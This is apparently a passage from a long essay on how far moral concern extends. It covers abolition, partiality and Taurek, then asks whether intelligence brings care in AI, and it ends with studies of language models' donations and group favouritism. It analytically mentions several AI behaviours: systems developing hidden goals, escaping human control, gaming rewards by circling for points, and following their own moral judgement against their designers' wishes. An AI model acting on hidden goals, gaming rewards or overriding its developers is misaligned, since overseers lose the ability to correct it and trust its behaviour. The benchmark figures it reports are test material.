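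Singer treats the pull towards family and tribe as instinct and the push outwards as reason. Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017), in *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle*, argue that everyone feels both, and that each has roots in both intuition and argument. Ten-month-old infants prefer to take toys from someone who speaks their own language, but 15-month-olds look longer at unequal divisions than at equal ones, as if they had expected equality. Three-year-olds give more to siblings and friends than to strangers, yet they tell a doll to share toys equally. There are also reasoned arguments for favouring those close to us, for instance that helping people nearby is more efficient.

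Where infants look and whose toys they take are very different from moral concern, and Graham and colleagues accept that experience might explain both. A theory with two opposing forces is also hard to refute unless it specifies when each will be stronger. The clearest condition Graham and colleagues give is threat, which makes people care about a narrower group.

### Threat, scarcity and institutions

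Threat is central to Buchanan and Powell's account of moral progress. They begin with water fleas, some species of which grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour uses energy and slows them down. They think hostility to outsiders develops in a similar way, though by degrees, in people who grow up among signs of attack, disease or fierce competition for resources. Where these signs are rare, hostility puts a group at a disadvantage because it loses opportunities to trade, intermarry and form alliances.

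Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning it spreads and lasts only where people have overcome these harsh conditions. Safety alone does not guarantee it, because it also depends on markets that reward dealing with strangers, on transport and communication, and on better moral concepts and reasoning. If this is right, Singer's arguments can work, but mainly on people who feel safe. The theory also explains why concern can narrow again. People respond to the threats they believe in, so a politician who convinces them that foreigners carry disease can undo earlier gains even if nothing else has changed. Buchanan and Powell do not think further widening is inevitable "or perhaps even probable".

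The evidence for the theory is suggestive. In experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, people from societies with developed markets divided money more fairly with strangers, and other research links infectious disease to stronger in-group bias across cultures. Both findings are correlations between societies that differ in many other ways, and sharing fairly with an anonymous partner is not the same as caring about foreigners. The 60-country survey fits the theory poorly, because people in richer countries were no more universalist than people in poorer ones.

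### The abolition of slavery

For most of history, arguments about slavery were about whom to enslave. Plato, as Singer notes, thought Greeks should stop enslaving defeated Greeks but could go on enslaving everyone else. In 1787 a committee of twelve men, most of them Quakers, began campaigning in London against the Atlantic slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most British colonies.

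If Singer is right, we would expect abolitionists to have argued from principles their opponents already professed, and slaveholders to have had trouble explaining why those principles did not apply. Much of the campaign seems to fit this. Its emblem showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", and a Christian would have found it hard to answer no. Buchanan and Powell also list the idea of inalienable rights among the motives for abolition. But the argument was very old, since Aristotle had already mentioned people who thought slavery was contrary to nature. Singer says the timing of moral progress depends on historical accidents, so his theory predicts the direction of change but not the two-thousand-year delay.

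If people reason mainly to defend their interests, their opinions on slavery should have matched their financial interests. In the American South they largely did. As cotton made slavery more profitable, its defenders went from calling it a necessary evil to calling it a positive good. British opinion fits this prediction poorly. More than 10,000 people in Manchester, a town that sold cotton goods to slave traders, signed a petition against the trade in 1788. The historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because it no longer paid, but Seymour Drescher later showed that the trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for 60 years.

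Buchanan and Powell's theory implies that opposition to slavery should have grown first among people with little to fear from the enslaved, and weakened when fear returned. Britons were an ocean away from the plantations, while white people in Jamaica and South Carolina lived in fear of revolt. The British campaign also collapsed in the mid-1790s, after the French Revolution turned violent and war broke out. But Parliament banned the slave trade during another war with France, when Britain was hardly secure.

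Graham and colleagues would expect people to widen their concern in some respects and not in others. The 1833 abolition law fits this well, since it ended slavery but paid £20 million in compensation to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Almost any compromise would fit, though, so the law is weak support for their view.

All these theories are about how the powerful came to care about others, and leave out what enslaved people did for themselves. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791 and defeated the French army, and a huge revolt in Jamaica preceded the 1833 law by less than two years. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has suggested that a society can benefit from including outsiders, partly because they may otherwise retaliate. Buchanan and Powell reply that exploited groups often cannot do enough damage to force change, and that retaliation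 cannot explain why people now protect animals, which cannot revolt. Haiti is an exception to the first point, and ending slavery in the United States took a civil war.

Argument best explains why the campaigners wanted abolition when it brought them no profit. Safety and distance help explain why they found a large audience in Britain, and force explains much of how slavery ended elsewhere. Reasoning did not make the change permanent either. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802, and abolished it again only in 1848.

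### The case for partiality

Slavery was wrong by almost any standard, so its abolition does not show that people should care equally about everyone. A person can oppose slavery and still think it right to put their own children first.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this view with the case of a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. If the man reasons that she is his wife and that morality permits a man to save his wife in such situations, Williams said, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough. Williams held that people have reasons to go on living because they love particular people and care about particular projects. If morality required them to set these aside whenever the total good demanded it, they would have to give up what makes them care about anything, including morality.

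Samuel Scheffler argued that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing the friend's needs as giving one reasons that a stranger's needs do not. Someone who would drop a friend whenever a stranger could benefit slightly more merely finds the friendship useful. So if people are ever right to value their relationships for their own sake, those relationships do give them such reasons.

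Neither argument justifies every kind of favouritism. Scheffler's applies only to relationships that people have good reason to value, which excludes a shared race and the link between two boys who have just learned that they both overestimate the number of dots. Fellow citizens are a harder case, because they share laws and institutions but most of them never meet. Scheffler also takes seriously the complaint that special duties can compound unfairness. When rich people owe one another extra help, poor outsiders are doubly disadvantaged because they lack both wealth and rich friends.

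### The impartialist answer

Impartialists can accept that parents should treat their own children differently from strangers. Parents usually know what their children need and are there to provide it, so all children are probably better off if parents look after their own. Singer therefore accepts special duties to family within an impartial framework. Williams would object that this gives a husband the wrong reason for saving his wife. But the justification does not have to be the husband's motive. He can save her out of love, and philosophers can separately ask whether it is good that husbands act this way.

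The impartial defence fails where favouritism does more harm than good. Rich parents who buy their child a second holiday can hardly say that children in general gain from it. Singer (1997), in *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, asks his students whether they would have to save a child from a shallow pond if it meant muddy clothes and a missed class. They all say yes. He then asks why it should matter if the child is far away and a donation would save them. Defenders of partiality can reply that a relationship gives extra reasons to help some people without removing the reasons to help others. Most of them could therefore accept Singer's conclusion when helping requires so small a sacrifice.

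The remaining disagreement is about large sacrifices, where both sides appeal to intuition. Singer, in *Outsiders*, points out that many past thinkers found it obvious that they owed more to people of their own race or religion. If their conviction did not make it true, strong feelings about fellow citizens do not settle the matter either. Crisp observes that universal benevolence equally needs more support than a strong feeling. Sidgwick denied that it is self-evident that we owe more to our own children, and Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree with him. The history of racism is a good reason to distrust intuitions about large, impersonal groups, but a much weaker reason to distrust the belief that parents owe their children more.

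### Empathy as a guide to need

The psychologist Paul Bloom, author of *Against Empathy*, accepts that people should care more about their close family. He objects to using empathy, in the sense of feeling what someone else feels, to decide who needs help. He compares it to a spotlight, which picks out whoever is near, familiar or appealing and leaves everyone else in the dark. People also can't feel a thousand times as much pain for a thousand people as for one. Graham and colleagues quote his claim that empathy makes "our dead children" matter so much more than "their dead children" and so fuels war. He recommends compassion, which means caring about people without sharing their feelings, together with reasoning about what would help them most.

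In an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995, participants who had tried to imagine the feelings of a sick girl were more likely than others to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children whose need was greater. Bloom has also relied on the identifiable victim effect, but the evidence for it is much weaker after the failed replications.

Some of Bloom's critics accept that empathy is biased but think people can direct it. According to Graham and colleagues, the psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that empathy depends on what people want to feel and is not a fixed supply that one group uses up at another's expense. He adds that people who feel something for those they help are more committed to helping. The philosopher Jesse Prinz agrees that moral action needs emotion but prefers anger at injustice. Graham and colleagues cite the oxytocin research as part of their evidence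 for a trade-off between insiders and outsiders, but that research is too weak to settle the question.

Bloom has a strong case about where to send help, because a feeling that favours the familiar is a bad measure of need. It is less clear whether people would send any help without feeling something. Even Singer does not rely on argument alone. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books remarks that his descriptions of suffering stir readers' emotions, and that his calm style heightens the effect.

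### Do numbers count among strangers?

In the notation used earlier, special ties can justify giving a stranger a lower weight, w, but they do not by themselves justify a low b, the exponent on the number of people. A mother might count a stranger as a hundredth of her daughter and still think ten strangers matter ten times as much as one. She might spend nearly all her money on her daughter and give $50 a year to charity. If that $50 could protect either one stranger or ten from the same disease, her love for her daughter gives her no reason to protect only one.

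The philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers matter even here. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs the whole dose, or five other people, who each need a fifth of it. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each person a 50% chance.

Part of Taurek's argument starts from partiality. If David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging the other five, and a friend of his could give it to him. Taurek inferred that five deaths cannot simply be worse than one, because then David and his friend would have to save the five. Derek Parfit replied that people may be permitted to favour themselves and their friends even when the result is worse. A patient may spend her savings on her own operation, but this hardly shows that the people she could have helped do not count. Someone with no tie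 to any of the six has no such permission.

Taurek also argued that losses to different people do not add up. Five people's mild headaches do not amount to one person's terrible headache, and in the same way nobody suffers five deaths. This directly challenges Singer, who recommends imagining that one lives the lives of everyone affected in turn and choosing the series one would prefer. Anyone who had to live all six lives would save the five rather than the one, but Taurek's point is that nobody lives all six.

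One reply, which Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed, does not depend on adding people's claims together. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or Bob. Their claims are equal, so a coin toss is fair. Now suppose Carol is next to Bob, and the rescuer could save them both. If he still tosses a coin between Ann and the other two, he does what he would have done without Carol, as if her life made no difference. To give her life the same significance as the others, he has to let it break the tie. Critics answer that Carol's claim wins only in combination with Bob's, so the argument still adds claims together, but Carol can make her complaint entirely on her own behalf.

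A second reply appeals to each person's chance of survival. Before any of the six knows who will need the whole dose, each has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if the rule is to save the larger group, and a 1 in 2 chance if the rule is to toss a coin, so all of them have reason to prefer the first rule. This may be little comfort to David once he learns that he needs the whole dose, but before he knew, he would have chosen that rule for his own sake.

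Taurek's argument also applies only to conflicts in which saving the many means losing someone else. It gives a donor no reason to protect only a hundred villagers when the same money would protect those hundred and nine hundred more.

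## Whether intelligence and care must grow together

Arguments and institutions have widened human concern in some times and places and not in others. Some researchers think intelligence and concern are linked more deeply than this history suggests, in any agent, whether a cell, a person or a machine. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest case for this. Its five authors include Thomas Doctor, a scholar of Buddhism, and Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how cells cooperate to build bodies.

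### Stress, care and the light cone

Doctor and colleagues base their argument on three definitions. Stress is the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal state. Care is concern to relieve stress, and intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it. By these definitions, a bacterium short of sugar is under stress, whether or not it feels anything. It cares because it spends energy to get sugar, and it is slightly intelligent because it sometimes succeeds.

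Care in this sense requires much less than kindness. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, uses the word similarly broadly, noting that drug cartels care about their operations just as Médecins Sans Frontières does.

Doctor and colleagues compare very different agents using what Levin calls the cognitive light cone. In physics, an event's light cone contains everything it could affect, or be affected by, without anything travelling faster than light. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) borrowed the term to describe how far away in space and time events can be for an agent to measure, model and try to affect them. The cone is as large as the largest goals the agent can pursue. A bacterium's goals extend to the sugar around it over a short time. A dog's extend further, but a dog probably cannot care about something that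 will happen 100 miles away in two months. Humans can work towards goals that will be reached only after their own deaths.

Doctor and colleagues distinguish this cone of care from a physical cone, which contains the states an agent could actually reach. In their chess example, a player may long for a checkmate that needs a queen and rooks already lost. That position is in the cone of care but not the physical cone. Another checkmate may be possible under the rules but too many moves ahead for the player to consider, which puts it in the physical cone only. Similarly, someone can grieve for the victims of an ancient plague, whom nobody can help, and feel nothing for a stranger whose medicine they could easily buy.

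### Caring for others as a source of intelligence

According to Doctor and colleagues, an agent that makes relieving others' stress a primary goal "necessarily increases" its cognitive boundary and its intelligence. The agent already has sensors that monitor its own condition, and it only has to turn some of them outwards. They give the example of neighbouring cells in the body, which can be joined by channels called gap junctions. When one cell is injured, calcium passes through these channels into the next. Nothing in the calcium shows which cell was hurt, so each cell responds to the injury as if it were its own. Doctor and colleagues write that the cells are no less selfish than before, but the self they serve has grown.

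In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to attain complete knowledge to help all sentient beings, wherever and whenever they live. This vow makes the bodhisattva's cone of care infinite at once. Because Doctor and colleagues hold that care translates into intelligence, they see the vow as the start of open-ended growth in intelligence and recommend it as a design principle for AI.

"Necessarily" is justified only for the range of the agent's goals. Resolving to rid the world of malaria doesn't teach a person anything about parasites. Doctor and colleagues accept that people who take the vow will mostly go on as before, and they draw the new bodhisattva as an ordinary physical cone inside an infinite cone of care. The vow may give people a reason to learn, just as some parents of children with rare diseases have become experts on them, but rivalry, greed and curiosity also lead people to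 learn.

Doctor and colleagues consider someone who vows instead to subjugate everyone in time and space for their own pleasure. They argue that this person's cone would be narrow despite the grand ambition, because one person's wants are limited and predictable. However, what an agent has to understand depends on the task as well as the wish behind it. A tyrant who wanted to rule everyone would have to anticipate how each person might resist.

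Their other comparison is with Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture, whom they imagine vowing to prevent the awakening of every being. They concede that his concern is universal and directed at others, but they answer that he only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less measuring and modifying than transforming them. That is doubtful, since stopping people who are trying to awaken can be as demanding as helping them. Even if it is true, Māra attends to every sentient being and wishes them all ill, so a very wide cone does not guarantee benevolence.

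### The thesis applied to people

Doctor and colleagues describe the cone in two ways that have different consequences for humans. In some passages, it marks the edge of what an agent *can* care about. In others, they judge an agent by what it spends energy trying to achieve.

If the cone covers what an agent can care about, human narrowness does not refute the thesis. Unlike a dog, a person who has never thought about a distant famine could still come to care about it. But the thesis then predicts only that more intelligent agents are capable of wider care, which would still be true if every brilliant person lived entirely for themselves.

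If the cone covers what an agent works for, the thesis makes a real prediction, but there are counterexamples. A chess champion may work only for the next title, while a volunteer of average ability spends her weekends helping refugees. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark each won a Nobel Prize in physics, and both supported Hitler before he came to power. The studies of cognitive ability and concern do not show that the prediction holds despite these cases.

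Doctor and colleagues could say that the volunteer is more intelligent than the champion because her goals cover more of the world. This would make the thesis true by definition, but "intelligence" would no longer mean the ability to plan, persuade and invent, which is what people worry about in a powerful machine.

Another problem is that the cone measures how far an agent's goals extend, not how many beings the agent wants to benefit. A ruler who plans an empire to last a thousand years has far larger goals than a nurse on a night shift. Doctor and colleagues partly allow for this by sketching cones of different shapes, including one for "the chauvinist", who settles most questions about the future with a one-sided story about the distant past.

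### A ceiling rather than a cause

The most defensible part of the thesis is that wide care requires intelligence. An agent cannot work to relieve suffering it is unable to represent. In symbols,

care ≤ f(intelligence)

where f is a ceiling that rises with intelligence. This does not imply that more intelligence brings wider care, any more than the fact that interpreters must know two languages implies that everyone who knows two languages will interpret.

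Even if intelligence only limits how much an agent can care, it can look like a cause of caring. Suppose that the agents at each level of intelligence are spread evenly between no care and the most they are capable of. Their average care is then half the maximum, so it doubles whenever the maximum doubles, even though intelligence hasn't motivated any of them to care. The correlation between intelligence and care would be strong across bacteria, dogs and humans, but weak among humans alone, because their maximums differ much less.

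Doctor and colleagues ask separately whether the pursuit of knowledge also expands care, and their answer is closer to no than to yes. In their view, an agent that vowed only to know everything would have no drive to change anything, and they suspect that its quest would become passive. Their main argument is therefore that care drives intelligence. Readers who conclude that smarter machines will be kinder have reversed this argument, though the paper encourages that reading by calling intelligence and compassion "tightly linked".

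### Replies open to the authors

The authors' best reply is that they are telling engineers what to build, not predicting what will happen. They recommend creating only beings with a large capacity for outward-facing compassion, which would be pointless advice if intelligence produced compassion by itself. Levin's later remarks in *Short thoughts on AI alignment* support this interpretation. He expects new kinds of minds to have motivations their makers did not put there. He was heartened that the first major new ability his laboratory found in Anthrobots, tiny living robots made of human cells, was healing, but he writes that nobody can guarantee that all such surprises will be positive.

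They could also appeal to long-run effects. *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023) describes stress, care and intelligence as a feedback loop. An agent that cares about more things meets harder problems, becomes more intelligent by working on them, and then notices more that needs relief. A selfish agent might satisfy its few wants and stop improving. But some goals that help nobody can never be completed. A machine whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi would always have another digit to find and a use for more computing power.

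The example of the cells suggests another reply, that agents which exchange enough information come to share one another's stress. This may be true of some agents, but they share stress because they are connected, not because they are intelligent. Merging also moves the boundary of the self without removing it. For example, the cells of a healthy body cooperate closely, but its immune system still kills intruders.

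Buddhism offers an argument that understanding leads to care. If there is no enduring self, an agent that grasps this has no reason to put itself first. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Buddhist wisdom the similar idea that an AI which understands interdependence will naturally give priority to everyone's well-being. But an agent with no reason to favour itself may still have no reason to help others, and could treat everyone equally by caring about nobody. Interdependence may also not last, since an AI that depends on people today may not depend on them once it can run its own power stations. Laukkonen and colleagues want designers to build care into AI deliberately.

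Finally, one could argue that humans are not yet intelligent enough for the link between intelligence and care to appear. Nothing we know about people can refute or support this claim.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph. His examples include machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island or to make as many paperclips as possible.

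Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any goal, as a good map can serve a rescuer or a burglar. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits well with Hume's view of reason, on which beliefs move people to act only when they also have a desire. A machine could learn every fact about human suffering, including the fact that people call it terrible, and still lack any wish to prevent it. But Bostrom does not think the thesis depends on this view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh them, or a highly intelligent machine might never form those beliefs. It might even have nothing that corresponds to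 human beliefs and desires.

Bostrom's paperclip maker also shows that the size of a cognitive light cone is a poor guide to kindness. Its goal is to have paperclips in every part of the universe it can reach, which is as large as a goal could be. Even a machine that cared about only one planet would have reason to spread widely, because resources from elsewhere would help it protect that planet.

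The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. The thesis also allows for a superintelligence that cares about every sentient being, which Bostrom thinks people might build through deliberate effort. If Bostrom is right, intelligence alone is no reason to expect either wide or narrow care.

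### Would a rational agent recognise moral reasons?

Many people doubt that a being far wiser than any human could devote itself to paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021) develop this doubt into an argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. But those who fear that AI will escape human control usually imagine a machine with general intelligence, like a person's but greater. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing and sometimes give them up. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life, so a machine that surpassed humans at everything should be able to do the same.

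Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it surpasses people in virtually every domain. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that it normally would not want to change them. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it will judge any change to that goal by how many paperclips would result, and caring about people would usually mean fewer. It might know enough about ethics to write excellent books on the subject without being motivated to act ethically.

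To explain why humans do revise their goals, Dung suggests that their final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up. This is not convincing, because people have starved themselves to death for a cause. A better explanation is that humans want many things at once. The sand-counter also gets bored, has friends and wants respect, all of which can give reasons to question the counting. A machine with a single goal would have no such reasons. But an AI trained on human writing may not have a single goal, so Dung's argument works best for the kind of machine that Bostrom imagined.

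Another objection relies on metaethics, the study of what morality is. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would discover them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If all three assumptions are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes a similar possibility, in which any rational agent might recognise moral laws as binding, and adds that an AI that did so would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to.

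Dung reports that in a 2020 survey about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the claim about motivation. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks people who believe in objective moral truth are more likely to reject the claim about motivation.

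Dung argues that even if both are true, they offer little protection. A machine could say "killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips. Philosophers who accept the claim about motivation would say that the machine had not made a genuine moral judgement, but everyone would still be dead. Bostrom likewise accepts that a fully rational agent might have to be moral, but an agent could lack whatever faculty that requires and still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

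Knowing the moral truth would not necessarily give an agent wide concern. If defenders of partiality are right, morality includes special duties to some people, and a perfectly moral AI might put those people first.

Dung discusses a more modest claim by the philosopher Peter Railton, who points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to other kinds of evidence together. If AI systems learn in the same way, most highly intelligent ones might turn out moral, even though immoral ones remain possible. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is about what is possible rather than what is usual. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it, but Railton's claim may cover both, and only evidence about how AI systems learn can settle the matter.

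Human history offers a little support for a link between intelligence and care. In a summary of his paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazism. Lenard and Stark did support it, but a tendency allows for exceptions. However, many leading scientists were Jewish or had close Jewish colleagues, so they had reasons to oppose the Nazis that were unrelated to their intelligence.

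*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true, but it is no reason to expect intelligence to widen concern, since values that serve an organism's survival are also the most likely source of narrow concern.

### What human narrowness implies about AI

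Humans are the most intelligent species on Earth, and most of them do little for distant strangers. This shows that human-level intelligence does not guarantee wide care, so an AI would not necessarily care widely just because it could do what people can do. Much greater intelligence might still have a different effect.

AI may not be as narrow in its concern as people are. If the evolutionary accounts are right, kinship, war and reputation made human concern narrow. An AI system has no relatives and no ancestors who survived raids. Bostrom would not be surprised if an intelligent social species from another planet showed loyalty to its group and worried about its reputation, because it would have evolved. He argues that an artificial mind need not care about such things.

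The opposite inference, that a machine more intelligent than humans will show wider concern than they do, is just as weak. Language, trade or religion may have widened human concern, and an AI would not necessarily respond to these influences as people did.

In AI, training takes the place of evolution. Most advanced systems go through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward certain results and the system adjusts to get more of them. Dung argues that this makes goals and ability independent in practice, since developers can train a system to become very good at earning almost any reward. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. He leaves open whether every kind of reward could produce a system able to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. If only some kinds can, then having such broad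 ability would limit which goals a system could have, though not necessarily to kind ones.

### How training could pass narrowness on

An AI system could still acquire narrow concern from human writing, even without sharing humans' evolutionary history. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in large amounts of human text. Laukkonen and colleagues cite evidence that these models' biases mirror human ones. If people write more about a single death nearby than about thousands far away, a model that predicts their words well will learn that pattern. But it will also learn from declarations of human rights and from Singer's books, so human text does not by itself determine whom the model will favour.

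Human ratings could select among these patterns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more common. Raters who find it natural to put their own country first may reward a model for doing so. Raters who barely notice the difference between a hundred victims and a hundred thousand will not reward a model for noticing it. Raters also see a compassionate paragraph but usually not what would happen if someone acted on it. This resembles the theory that donors ignore results because praise depends on what others can easily see. Developers can reduce this problem by having a model check its answers against written principles, a method that Laukkonen and colleagues describe, but somebody has to decide how much weight those principles give to outsiders.

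An AI system's concern may also be narrow because its builders designed it that way. Bostrom suggests that we can predict what a superintelligence will want by looking at who builds it and what goals they want it to have. A company that sells an assistant wants it to serve the customer, and an army wants its systems to serve the army. An assistant may book the last hospital appointment for its user without feeling loyalty or hostility, but a patient who needed the appointment more still goes without. Rival firms or countries can also continue their conflict through systems that serve them faithfully, even if those systems have no group instincts of their own.

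This last route seems the most likely to persist. Developers may try to remove a bias that a model has picked up from text or ratings, but they have a reason to keep loyalty, because customers pay for it. Loyalty can have limits. A lawyer, for example, works for one client but may not lie to the court. An assistant could also put its user first and still treat harm to a thousand outsiders as far worse than harm to one.

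Levin adds that training a system to care about everybody is difficult because people disagree about what a good life or a good society is. Developers have to choose whose values to use, and some people will think that choice harmful. He also believes that a system's own motivations may have little to do with what its makers force it to do. Laukkonen and colleagues raise the more familiar worry that a system may develop hidden goals that differ from those its developers specified. If that happens, developers may not get the trait they reward, whether it is wide concern or loyalty.

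## How language models distribute concern

The Greatest Good Benchmark (2025), which tests how far language models agree with utilitarian statements, found that they strongly endorse impartial beneficence. Making models choose between particular recipients is more informative than asking them about principles, because a person can agree that everyone deserves equal help and still spend nearly everything on their own family.

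Unlike a human donor, a language model that chooses to give money away loses nothing, because it couldn't have spent the money itself. Researchers can design a game in which the model must give up points it could have kept, or they can record which requests it refuses to help with. Both methods come closer to measuring action than a questionnaire does, but neither shows what a model would sacrifice.

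### One victim or three million

Raiyan adapted the experiments on identified victims for 16 models from nine developers and collected 51,955 usable answers. Raiyan told each model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole-dollar amount. In the first experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 when the appeal described one named child and $3.79 when it gave statistics about a famine affecting millions (d = 0.22).

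Raiyan calls this about twice the human average for single victims, but seems to have read a correlation of 0.10 in the human meta-analysis as a d of 0.10. The equivalent d is about 0.20, almost the same as for the models. The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Developer | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
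| Llama 3 70B, trained to follow instructions | Meta | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, without that training | Meta | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Cohen's d is a poor guide here. In a human experiment, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another. For a single model, it reflects how much the answers vary when researchers repeat or reword the question, and some models' answers hardly vary. A difference of five cents is enough to give Claude Opus 4.6 a d of −0.30.

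The same problem weakens Raiyan's claim that training models to follow instructions and please users amplifies the effect. The main evidence is that d is three times as high in the trained version of Llama 3 70B as in the untrained one. But the gap is 99 cents in the trained version, compared with 86 cents in the untrained one. d differs mostly because the trained model's answers are more uniform, although the $5 limit may have hidden a larger gap.

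The first experiment changed identification and the number of victims together, but a later one varied them separately. A full personal story raised the average gift to one victim from $3.33 to $3.60, and to a group of eight from $3.13 to $3.59. In the original Israeli experiment, identification raised donations only for a single child, but the models also gave more to an identified group. A name alone had little effect. When Raiyan added details one at a time, a child's age raised donations, adding her sex, name and home city lowered them, and only a full story brought them back up.

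In all but the first experiment, Raiyan told the models to answer "as a person would". This makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that follows the instruction may be predicting how a donor would behave, and the published research would lead it to predict a preference for the named child. When Raiyan asked the models directly about this preference, known as the identifiable victim effect, 94.5% of the answers described it correctly.

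Raiyan also gave some models a short lesson about the effect before they donated. These models gave just as much to the named child but 18 cents less to the others, which widened the gap from 36 cents to 54. Raiyan reports that this closely reproduced the human result, but a similar lesson had the reverse effect on people, making them less generous to Rokia.

### Reasoning before giving

Developers often get better answers to difficult questions by asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. Raiyan compared three versions of this instruction with none:

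| Instruction | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Reason step by step about the situation and the effect of a gift | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reason about what the victims feel and suffer | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Reason about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised the gift to the named child by 26 cents but barely raised the gift to the millions. Raiyan suggests that a model builds on its own words, so one sympathetic sentence about the child leads to another. This is plausible, but Raiyan did not check it against the models' reasoning.

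The utilitarian instruction removed the gap, mostly by raising the gift to the many by 40 cents. However, an instruction to count lives saved per dollar comes close to telling the model what to conclude. The result shows that a short prompt can redirect a model's concern, which is useful to anyone who deploys one, but it doesn't show that models become more impartial when they reason without being told how.

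### How donations change with the number of victims

To test sensitivity to numbers, Raiyan varied the number of victims from one to three million. The average donation fell from $3.29 to $2.38. In the notation used earlier,

b = ln(2.38/3.29) / ln(3,000,000) ≈ −0.02

which means that gifts fell by about 5% with each tenfold increase in the number of victims. The human studies gave little sign of such a decline. Models differed here too. Llama 3 70B's gifts fell steeply as the number rose, while Granite 3.3, a small model from IBM, and Alibaba's Qwen3 did not respond to it at all.

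The $5 limit made it impossible to find much sensitivity. To give in proportion, a donor who gives $3.29 for one victim would have to give almost $10 million for three million victims. Even a jump to the full $5 would have produced a b of only 0.03. The limit explains why gifts did not rise much, but not why they fell.

The models may have had a sensible reason for giving less when more people were in need. Three dollars can make a noticeable difference to one hungry person but seems to achieve nothing against a famine. This reasoning is mistaken if the money would feed the same number of people either way, but the models had to guess what a gift would do because the prompt didn't specify it. They were also told to answer as a person would, and may have drawn on the many written accounts of donors becoming numb to mass suffering as the numbers grow.

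Models respond differently to scale when asked to help someone do harm. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 models on requests for advice on gaining power or reducing someone else's. When the user wanted to take power from another party, the models refused 13.8% of requests targeting an individual and 41.3% of those targeting a whole society. Requests that shifted nobody's power showed no such trend, so the models were not just more cautious about large groups. But a society also has elections and laws, and the models may have refused in order to protect those rather than because more people would be harmed.

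### Arbitrary groups

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports the largest test of minimal groups with language models, covering 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. A simulated society usually had eight agents, all run by the same model, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could see a log of what it had given and received. Chen then gave the agents single decisions that differed in one respect at a time, such as whether they could see the group labels or the log.

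In the costless version of the task, the prompt told the agent that it would "receive nothing either way". The costly version let it keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the in-group member minus those given to the out-group member, so 10 means that the insider got everything and 0 means equal treatment. The table shows how much of this came from the label alone, and how much the log of past rounds added:

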